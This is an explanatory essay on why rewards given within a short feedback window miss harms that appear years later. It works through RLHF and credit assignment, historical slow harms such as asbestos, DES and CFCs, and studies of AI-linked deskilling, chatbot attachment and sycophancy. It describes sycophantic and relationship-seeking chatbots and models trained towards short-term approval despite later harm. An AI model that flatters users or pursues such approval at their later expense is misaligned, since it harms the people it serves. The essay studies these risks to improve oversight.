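# Overseeing AI Actions Whose Harms Appear Years Later

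## How a reward given today misses a harm that comes years later

Developers train most modern AI systems partly on judgements of what the systems have just done. A *developer* is the organisation that trains a system and puts it on the market. An *overseer*, which can be a person, an institution or another model, looks at an action, such as an answer to a medical question, and scores it or decides whether the system may go on acting. The score is the *reward*, the number that training pushes the system to increase. This works tolerably well when the quality of an action soon becomes clear. But some actions do good at once and harm years later, and the overseer has to score them long before the harm appears.

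### What a rating covers

The best-known way of turning human judgement into reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model, a program that produces text, to respond to users' questions. Second, people compare answers, and the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

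OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, was trained with rewards given as soon as it answered a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. In the reinforcement step, the model answered a customer's prompt, a reward model trained on those rankings scored the answer, and the episode (one complete run, from first action to last reward) ended. The score could not reflect what a customer might later do with such an answer.

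The *feedback window* is the period after an action during which its observed results can still change the reward or the approval decision. For InstructGPT, the window was close to zero because raters saw the text but none of its results. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web browsers, have a longer window. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes agent training runs of 10 to more than 100 turns, typically with one reward at the end for success or failure, so the window lasts about as long as the task. A hospital testing a diagnostic model before buying it might have a window of six months.

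A rater can mark an answer down because she expects it to cause trouble later. The reward then depends on her forecast, and the InstructGPT team found such forecasts hard to get. They at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". Labelers instead checked for things visible in the text, such as violent content or a tone unfit for a customer assistant. Their difficulty was uncertainty about use, and a harm eight years off adds uncertainty about time. It isn't clear that later methods avoid this problem. Constitutional AI, which bases part of the rating on a written list of principles, still generally judges isolated outputs, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026).

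### Two actions and a 30-day window

*Latency* is the time between an action or exposure and the first appearance of the harm it causes. For asbestos, it is decades. The reward misses any harm whose latency is longer than the feedback window.

Suppose a model can take either of two actions. Action A earns 1 now and carries a 2% chance of a loss of 100 in year eight. Action B earns 0.8 now and does no later harm. An overseer who judges each action by its first 30 days sees that A earns more and rewards it, even though A's expected value is 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.

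Even if a distant loss should count for less, A is worse than B at any discount rate below about 33% a year. At 5% a year, for example, the expected loss of 2 shrinks to 2 / 1.05⁸, or about 1.35, and A is still worth −0.35.

| What the overseer counts | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results within 30 days | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| All results, undiscounted | −1.00 | 0.80 | B |
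| All results, discounted at 5% a year | −0.35 | 0.80 | B |
| All results, discounted at 33.4% a year | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal |

The window therefore gives everything after day 30 a weight of zero, whereas ordinary discounting only reduces the weight of later outcomes. Lowering the discount rate does not help, because there is no later reward to discount. RLHF implementations usually apply no discounting, Lambert notes, but each episode consists of only one prompt and one answer.

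Training can turn A's small lead into a strong habit. RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum of that objective, the odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Take a model that starts out indifferent, and set β at 0.1. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 the odds become e², about 7.4 to 1, so the model chooses A 88% of the time. Had the reward included the expected loss, A would have scored −1 and the model would choose it about once in 66 million tries. The optimiser does its job correctly in both cases.

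Fixing the loss in year eight is a simplification that makes early detection look slightly harder than it is, because real delays vary. If the loss were equally likely to occur at any moment, with the same average delay of eight years, about 1% of the losses would appear within 30 days and A would score 0.98. A window of ten months would catch about 10% of them, enough to lower A's score to B's. But by then only one use of A in 500 would have produced a visible loss, so the overseer would need to follow thousands of uses and recognise that A caused each loss. If the delay had a minimum of several years, there would be no early losses to detect.

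### Hidden harm, rare harm and sparse reward

Delay is easy to mistake for other difficulties that have different cures.

A harm may already exist but go unseen. If a coding model leaves a security hole in a program, the hole is there from the start, and a good enough audit would find it within the window. With action A, nobody is worse off on day 30, so even a better method of detecting injuries would find none. The distinction is less clear when a present defect leads to a later injury, since an overseer who knows that security holes lead to break-ins can penalise the hole. Some harms are also both late and hard to notice. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which deals with the emotional effects of chatbots, treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single exchange, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm.

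An overseer can detect a rare harm by watching more uses, provided the harm comes soon. Suppose the loss that A causes in 2% of uses came the next day instead of in year eight. An overseer who watched 100 uses would have a 13% chance of seeing no loss, and with 1,000 uses that chance would fall to about two in a billion. But because the loss comes in year eight, even a million uses in the first month will show nothing.

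In reinforcement learning, a *sparse reward* is a signal that is zero nearly everywhere. With a lock that has one right combination, for example, almost every attempt earns nothing, but the right one opens the door immediately. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the literature for often confusing sparsity with delay. When outcomes are delayed, actions may cause them very frequently, but they arrive later. A sparse signal calls for more exploration, meaning more varied attempts until one succeeds, whereas more attempts at action A would mostly cause more losses.

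### Which action to blame

Even if the overseer is still there to record the loss in year eight, someone must work out what caused it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier action deserves praise or blame for an outcome. Marvin Minsky described this problem in AI in 1961, and delay makes it harder.

One reason is that the number of possible histories grows rapidly with the number of choices. Ten successive choices between two options allow 1,024 histories, and thirty allow more than a billion. Another reason, which Pignatelli and colleagues point out, is that most methods treat closeness in time as a sign of causation, so they reinforce whatever happened just before the outcome even when a much earlier action was responsible. For example, a common setting in language-model training multiplies the influence of a later surprise by 0.95 for each step between the action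 and the surprise, which leaves 0.6% of the influence after 100 steps.

Repeated training can assign blame to earlier steps, but slowly. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each estimate using the next one, needs exponentially more updates as the number of delay steps grows. Giving every step the final score is no better. Zhang observes that in a long agent task, one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

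Researchers have made real progress on this problem. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for language models alone, published between January 2024 and July 2026. But nearly all of that work deals with delays within an episode whose final outcome is known. RUDDER, for example, learns from completed episodes how to redistribute a late reward to the steps that earned it. If a harm takes eight years to appear, RUDDER would have no completed episodes to learn from until year eight.

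Even then, the evidence may be inconclusive. Zhang shows that experimenters can measure credit if they can restore the exact state before an action, try an alternative, and run both branches forward under the same conditions. They can do this with a sandboxed computer but not with a town. Records alone can fail to show even whether an action helps or hurts. In Zhang's example, a hidden condition, present half the time, determines which of two actions the model takes, and every recorded outcome is a success. The records would be identical whether the first action raised the average reward by one half or lowered it by one half. Outside the laboratory, as Denton and colleagues note, people meet AI alongside many other personal and social influences, which makes a late outcome hard to trace to any particular model behaviour.

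### Why the overseer cannot simply wait

Withholding the reward until the true result is known does not help if the model has been replaced by then. If developers replace their models every six months, sixteen generations will have passed by year eight, and correcting the model that took action A would change nothing that anyone uses.

Meanwhile, its successors have probably learned the same thing from the same 30-day window. If together they take action A a million times a year, they will have taken it eight million times when the first losses appear. At a 2% loss rate, those actions will lead to about 160,000 losses. Banning A that day would prevent none of them, and they would keep arriving until year sixteen.

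A developer could instead wait to release each model until its eight-year results were known. But it would then be selling a product sixteen generations old against competitors who had not waited, and the trial would have covered only the uses its testers thought of.

A late result can still be used to train the next generation of models if somebody kept the records and the current model still does something recognisable as action A. How well the result will apply is uncertain, because training methods change along with the models. Lambert describes four successive standard recipes for this stage of training since 2022. Denton and colleagues find that evidence of long-term effects, where it exists, generally emerges after a model's development and rarely informs the objectives or data that shape the model's behaviour.

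### Teaching the model and governing the developer

The overseer needs a reward to train the model now, but the correct reward depends on harms that may not appear for years. The overseer therefore has to use a substitute, such as a prediction, an early measurement, or the result of a simulation, as in hindsight training. The model then learns any error in the substitute. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that biased or noisy feedback can reinforce unsafe shortcuts that bring short-term success but greater long-term harm.

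Governing the developer does not require the answer so early. A company can outlive sixteen of its models, and in year eight it can still keep records, set money aside, withdraw a product and pay for damage. Monitoring, liability, bonds and rules about who must prove safety therefore act on the company and affect the model only indirectly. A fine in year eight does not change a retired model, and it can prevent the harm only if the developer anticipated the fine when deciding what to reward. Even a developer who fears the fine still has to work out which of its model's actions is action A. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to find that action but does not help identify it, and a better forecast does little good if the developer has no reason to use it.

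Approval by a human reviewer does not fit neatly into either of the two jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for approval to be more than a formality: good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to review it, the authority to intervene, and some means of changing the outcome. With action A, a reviewer in the first month may have the authority and the means but has no evidence of harm. The evidence arrives in year eight, too late to change the outcome of the uses already made.

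Rules for developers also take time to show their full effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated firms learn and reorganise, often in ways that move a risk elsewhere instead of removing it, and that the largest effects of a regulation may appear long after it comes into force. A regulator who judges a new rule by its first year can therefore make the same mistake as the overseer who chose A.

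## What asbestos, DES, CFCs and other slow harms show about latency

Regulators of drugs and chemicals faced the problem of action A long before anyone trained an AI system. They judged products by results that came within months, and some of those products caused cancer, infertility or damage to the atmosphere decades later. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the fullest attempt to learn from such histories. It collects 14 case studies, and a second volume followed in 2013. Latency explains nearly all of the delay in some cases and little of it in others.

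### Four parts of a delay

The time between a harmful product's first use and the end of its use has four parts. The first is latency, the period before there is any harm to observe. People then need time to notice that something is wrong, to show which product caused the harm (*attribution*), and to act, with a ban or another measure that stops most new exposure.

If each year of use causes $h$ eventual injuries, the total is

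$$H = h\,(t_{\text{latency}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Action A causes 20,000 losses for each year of use, so the eight years of latency alone account for the 160,000 losses counted earlier. Suppose people then take three years to notice the losses, two to attribute them and five to act. Use lasts 18 years and the total rises to 360,000, of which faster institutions could have prevented up to 200,000. In its preface, the agency calls the losses still to come on the day of a ban a "pipeline". The formula assumes steady use, but the use of asbestos and CFCs grew for decades, so a later year of delay caused more losses than an earlier one.

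The table applies the split to six harms. DES (diethylstilboestrol) is a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and thalidomide is a sedative that some women took during pregnancy. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily or waxy compounds that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment. Asbestos has two rows because it causes both asbestosis, scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

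| Harm | Use begins | Latency | Noticed | Attributed | Ban or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, Britain | 1880 | 10 years or more | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 |
| Mesothelioma, Britain | 1880 | About 40 years | 1955 | 1964 | 1999 |
| Cancer in DES daughters, US | 1947 | About 20 years | 1970 | 1971 | 1971 |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930 | Up to 50 years | 1985 | 1974, by prediction | 1987 (treaty) |
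| PCBs in wildlife | 1929 | Unknown | 1966 | 1969 | 1979 (US production) |
| Thalidomide birth defects, West Germany | 1957 | About 8 months | 1960–61 | 1961 | 1961 |

Giving each part a single date takes some judgement. For instance, the last column overstates how long heavy asbestos use continued, because European Union imports fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, well before the ban.

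### Thalidomide and DES

The German company Grünenthal put thalidomide on sale in October 1957. Taken in early pregnancy, the drug could stop a child's limbs from forming, and it harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Doctors in separate hospitals each saw a few cases and didn't realise until 1960 or 1961 that a very rare defect was becoming common. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the defect to thalidomide, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany the same month. The wave of affected births there ended about eight months later.

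DES also did its damage during pregnancy, but the resulting cancers took about twenty years to appear. According to Ibarreta and Swan's chapter on the drug for the European Environment Agency, Arthur Herbst's team at Massachusetts General Hospital reported in 1970 that seven young women had a rare vaginal cancer, which the hospital had never found in that age group. A year later the team compared eight patients with 32 women without the cancer, four for each patient. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. If DES had no effect, the exposed daughter in each of those seven groups of five would have a one in five chance of being the patient, and the chance of this happening in all seven groups would be about 1 in 78,000. Seven months after Herbst published the comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told doctors not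 to give DES to pregnant women.

Once doctors had noticed cases, they linked the cancers to DES about as quickly as they had linked birth defects to thalidomide. Both harms were so unusual that a handful of cases stood out. But the DES cancers took much longer to appear, so American doctors prescribed the drug in pregnancy for 24 years, to an estimated 4.8 million women, while thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for four. The longer delay also made the cause harder to trace. A mother who had taken thalidomide could remember a sedative from the previous winter, while Herbst had to establish what women had taken some twenty years earlier.

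He was also lucky. The cancer struck fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters, but his hospital had an unusual number of these daughters because two early promoters of DES had run their experiments there. Ibarreta and Swan think the link might never have been found if the first seven patients had gone to several different hospitals. Doctors would then probably have missed the daughters' more common injuries too, which included malformations of the uterus, premature births and miscarriages. None of these is strange enough on its own to make a doctor ask about a drug the patient's mother once took.

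Countries acted on the same evidence years apart. The Dutch health ministry advised against using DES in pregnancy in 1974, and the French authorities changed the drug's label in 1977. There are reports of its use in Spain as late as 1983.

### A century of asbestos warnings

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, dates the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported lung injuries among asbestos workers. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told an official inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Nobody checked the story or examined the factory's other workers, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. That same year a French inspector reported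 about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers. In 1917 British officials found too little evidence to justify further action, but by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The decisive evidence on asbestosis came in 1930, when two government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found the disease in a quarter of them. The rate was 66% among those with at least 20 years in the industry and zero among those with less than four. A four-year trial on new workers could easily have found nothing wrong. Even the 66% was probably too low, because the inspectors saw only people still well enough to work.

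Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931, but only in parts of manufacturing, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions between then and 1968. The rules did not cover the people who installed the material. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, he found asbestosis in 339.

Factories kept reducing their dust, which created a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, so if a factory halves its dust every ten years, today's cases result from dust levels four to six times today's. Management can always reply that conditions have improved, and no data yet exist to prove it wrong. Murray himself told the 1906 inquiry that employers now took considerable trouble over dust. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of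 lung cancer among long-exposed workers in Rochdale, but too few of them had spent 20 years in the improved conditions to measure the risk those conditions posed. Nine years later, researchers following the same workers suggested that the hazard might have disappeared completely. An AI developer that replaces its model every six months can likewise answer any finding about an old model by saying that the model has since improved.

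As smoking spread, it became harder to attribute an asbestos worker's lung cancer to asbestos. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk by five and smoking alone by ten, but together they multiplied it by more than fifty. Mesothelioma was easier to trace because it has no other common cause. After a South African doctor noticed a cluster of cases in 1955, he and a pathologist found earlier asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 patients, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. Cases could have been found much earlier, since one London hospital's pathology records, which went back to 1917, contained 76.

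Many people became ill because governments were slow to ban asbestos after it was linked to disease. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000, or about 65%, of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. The other 18,600 had already been exposed by 1965 or would have been exposed despite the earlier ban. For Britain, Slavin (2006), in *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous*, gives an estimate of 90,000 mesothelioma deaths between 1968 and 2050, with 65,000 of them after 2001, when the ban was already in force.

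### When the harm outlasts its source

*Persistence* is the tendency of a substance or a change to remain after its source has stopped. It adds a wait after the ban that the four-part split leaves out. If a gas leaves the atmosphere at a rate proportional to its concentration, the fraction left $t$ years after emissions stop is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the gas's lifetime. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that damages the ozone layer, has a lifetime of about five years, so 2% is left after twenty years. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a lifetime of about a century, so 37% is left after a hundred years.

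Joe Farman, a co-discoverer of the ozone hole, wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on CFCs. He expected ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to their late-1970s level between 2050 and 2060. Skin cancers will lag behind that recovery, since they appear 30 to 40 years after exposure to the extra ultraviolet light that a thinner ozone layer lets through.

CFCs are the only case here in which scientists identified the cause before anyone had noticed a harm. In the early 1970s James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all the way to Antarctica, using a detector he had designed that could pick up one part in a trillion. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) describes how the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then worked out what would happen to these CFCs. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they must drift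 up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a chain reaction that frees the chlorine to react again. The work took Molina and Rowland only four months because other scientists had already published all the data.

Sources disagree on whether governments then acted quickly. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes an "immediate global response" to the 1974 warning. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1977, on a "reasonable expectation" of harm. But Europe's cap on production capacity had little effect, since most plants were running well below capacity, and foam makers soon took up the CFCs that spray cans no longer used. Farman argues that serious negotiations began only after severe depletion had occurred. His group reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty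 that limits CFCs, in 1987. The thirteen years from warning to treaty were far shorter than the delay over asbestos, though longer than the delay over thalidomide. The benefit was large. CHE (2013), a network concerned with environmental health, cites a United Nations estimate of 20 million skin cancers avoided.

Scientists nearly missed the ozone hole. Farman's group found it in long-running measurements begun out of curiosity about Antarctica, and NASA's software had flagged the agency's very low ozone readings as "suspect".

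The persistence of PCBs also made their harms harder to attribute. Mass production began in 1929, and companies outside the Soviet Union and China had made about 1.5 million tonnes by 1988. In the European Environment Agency's chapter on PCBs, Koppe and Keys describe two separate discoveries of harm, the first involving workers. In 1936, several workers at a New York plant developed a disfiguring skin disease, and three died. The following year, a Harvard researcher showed PCB makers and health officials that rats exposed to the chemicals suffered severe liver damage. US production continued for another 42 years.

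The second discovery began in 1966, when the Swedish chemist Søren Jensen found unknown molecules in sea eagles, which he took two more years to identify as PCBs. By the 1970s nearly 80% of female seals in the Baltic were infertile, and damage to the uterus rose with the level of pollutants, PCBs in particular. Tests on commercial PCBs understated their toxicity in the wild, because PCBs are mixtures and animals tend to retain some of the more toxic components. Mink that ate contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered about as much harm as mink that ate three times as much commercial PCB.

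Monsanto, the manufacturer, publicly denied that the chemicals were highly toxic. In an internal plan from 1969, it admitted that contamination had reached very remote parts of the world and warned that stopping production would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar". A company that expects this has a reason to delay attribution, however long the harm itself takes to appear.

### What an approver could have known

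Most of these products reached the market without anything like a modern approval, but it is still worth asking what evidence a careful approver would have had at the time.

Someone approving asbestos in 1880 would have known very little about its harms, since the first reports of disease were 18 years away. An approver in 1931 would have known about asbestosis and perhaps heard the first suspicions of lung cancer, but would not have known about mesothelioma. An approver of PCBs in 1929 would have had a partial warning, because thirty years earlier doctors had identified the same skin disease that PCBs cause among workers in the chlorinated chemicals industry. She would also have known that PCBs were very stable, since this was one of their selling points. From that she could have inferred that any harm would take a long time to put right, though not that PCBs would harm seals.

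Nobody approving DES in 1947 could have predicted that it would cause a particular vaginal cancer twenty years later, but they had ample reason to ask for long-term tests, which no one had done. Researchers had reported cancers in laboratory animals since 1938, and scientists knew that chemicals could cross the placenta. One of the drug's early promoters had noticed darkened skin around the nipples of exposed newborns, a sign that the hormone was reaching them.

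No one had shown that DES worked, either. The early trials had no control groups, and in 1953 a large randomised trial found that it did not prevent miscarriage. A 1978 reanalysis, using methods available in 1953, concluded that DES had made miscarriage and other complications more likely. The approver could have prevented at least 18 years of exposure without foreseeing the cancers if she had insisted on evidence of benefit or reviewed her decision when the trial came out.

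Something similar happened with thalidomide in the United States. The drug's maker, Grünenthal, had not tested it on pregnant animals, and tests on rats or mice might well have missed the birth defects it caused. In 1960, before anyone had linked the drug to these defects, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey began withholding approval because she found the evidence of safety inadequate, and she kept it off the American market.

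CFCs are the hardest case. Farman concludes that a conventional risk assessment in 1965 would have found no grounds for concern. CFCs did not burn and were barely toxic, and industry had released them for more than 30 years with no apparent harm. Laboratory experiments in 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine helps break down ozone, but an expert would probably have dismissed these results because ozone would outnumber CFCs by at least 10,000 to one at the relevant altitude. Farman finds it paradoxical that the inertness that made CFCs safe to handle also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer.

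### Harms nobody foresaw and warnings nobody heeded

The European Environment Agency distinguishes three states of knowledge in its conclusions to the 2001 volume. Under risk, people know the possible harms and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible harms but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know what the harms might be. The agency places CFCs before 1974 and mesothelioma before 1959 under ignorance. Asbestosis was not in that category after 1898.

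The economist John Kay has written that the asbestos tragedy was not fundamentally anyone's fault and that nature had played "a cruel trick". That is a fair description of mesothelioma before 1959, but not of asbestosis, which inspectors described in 1898 and measured in 1930. Strict dust control in the 1930s, even if adopted only to prevent asbestosis, would also have prevented many mesotheliomas that nobody yet knew to expect.

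The authorities already had reports about the harm to asbestos workers and did not act on them, so a better forecast would have done little to help. The remedies for this kind of failure are a duty to investigate warnings, inspectors with power to enforce the rules, and an agreed level of proof at which action must follow. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee attributes the delay partly to firms that face short-term costs and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a cause.

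Those remedies would not have helped with CFCs before 1974, because there was no warning to heed. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* suggests judging a new substance by how long it lasts, how widely it spreads and whether its effects could be reversed. An approver can answer these questions without knowing what the harm will be. Scale also matters, whatever the harm turns out to be. Users released about 30,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs between 1930 and 1948, and about 507,000 tonnes in 1970 alone, so the mistake would have been far smaller if it had been discovered in 1948.

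Many persistent things are harmless, so persistence is weak evidence of harm. It helps a regulator judge how long a mistake would last, which makes it a better reason for extra testing, long-term monitoring or a limit on early use than for a ban.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

How far these histories generalise depends on how the European Environment Agency chose them. According to its introduction, the 2001 volume drew on well-known hazards that were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. All 14 were "false negatives", meaning things once thought harmless that proved harmful. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors chose topics with the help of an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of occupational health specialists. They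 added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning, and again found that there had been more than enough evidence to act earlier.

The main objection to this method is that it can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because it leaves out harmless products that also attracted warnings. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new products, 20 will cause serious late harm. Early warnings appear for 18 of those 20, and for one in five of the 980 harmless products. A historian who studies only the disasters finds that 90% of them had an early warning. A regulator who bans every product with a warning bans 214, and is right about 18 of them, or 8%. If only one in a hundred of the harmless products had attracted a warning, the regulator would have been right about 65% of the time, but the historian would still have found warnings in 90% of the disasters.

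The European Environment Agency knew of the gap. In 2001 it asked industry representatives for examples of needless regulation, but found none that it considered suitable. The second volume examined about 80 alleged false alarms, according to the agency's summary.

The two volumes therefore cannot show that regulators should act on early warnings in general. Several narrower conclusions don't depend on how the cases were selected. Asbestos shows that a harm can be absent for the first four years and common after 20, which is enough to refute the claim that a few clean years prove a product safe. The latency lacuna follows from arithmetic whenever a product changes faster than its harms appear. The case for reviewing DES in 1953 rested on its failure to prevent miscarriages, which was already clear at the time. The lesson about long-term monitoring is less secure, because the histories show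 what monitoring found, or would have found, for harmful products, but not what it would cost to monitor all the others.

The selection also introduces a bias in the other direction, because the delays in the table come only from harms that somebody eventually noticed and traced to their cause. The harm from DES was very nearly missed.

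## Which harms from AI arrive late, and what has been measured

Herbst's patients fell ill about twenty years after their mothers took DES. ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022, about a fifth of that time, and most trials of chatbots' emotional effects last three to five weeks. All claims about late harm from AI therefore rely on extrapolation, some much more than others.

Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for training that concentrates on what people prefer in the moment and gives too little weight to later consequences. Their paper surveys other researchers' evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, and compares the immediate benefits of AI in each area with its possible long-term harms. They don't claim that training methods are the only cause of those harms. The survey includes both measured effects and warnings, and separating them by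 mechanism helps an overseer know where to look. For example, a lost skill shows when the person works without the tool, while a flaw in software may show only when somebody attacks the program.

### Skills that fade while results improve

Denton and colleagues take their long-term evidence on skill from a hospital study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spent a year with cancer specialists at a five-site hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people work and explain their thinking aloud.

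In the early months, planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But a dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists admitted they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to.

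That exercise was the only direct test of skill. The rest of the evidence is mostly clinicians' self-reports, with no comparison group working without AI. Partway through, the researchers also added a display showing who had changed a plan and why, which altered what they were studying. Denton and colleagues say the study found "a gradual erosion of expertise", which seems too strong. The study is decent evidence that experienced clinicians felt their judgement getting worse while the numbers their managers watched were improving.

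Studies of colonoscopy provide firmer measurements. A standard measure of endoscopists' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed.

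| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for any growth of at least 5 mm, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

The Polish fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study did not randomly assign endoscopists to AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was about six per hundred examinations in both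 periods.

The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill. Its endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since it hadn't improved their detection. A true fall of three or four percentage points would be compatible with both studies, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

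If the Polish result holds, it also changes how to interpret the trials that found a benefit from AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the same doctors worked with and without AI in those trials, and their unassisted detection had already fallen by six points. Detection with AI would then be only about two points above its original level. A trial that starts after doctors begin using AI can't measure this earlier decline, because the decline would already have affected its comparison group.

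Neither study followed patients long enough to count cancers. Both measured changes in detection over months, so the harm that would matter most, cancer developing from a missed growth, is still an inference.

### Attachment that grows as enjoyment fades

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the feedback window itself. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity, to make five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and asked for ratings after each conversation.

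In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues likewise conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in AI training overstate people's long-term approval.

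Attachment, by contrast, increased. The researchers measured it mainly by how sad users felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Such sadness isn't necessarily a harm, since people also feel it about good friends, but these users felt less understood over the month, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

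Flattery shows a similar pattern, though the effects are small. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic AI (one designed to agree with them), and others with a neutral or challenging one. Another group had no AI. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A reward based on that choice would therefore favour the version that left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact.

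Other trials give less reason for alarm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked longer. Average loneliness fell slightly, which is also hard to interpret because there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

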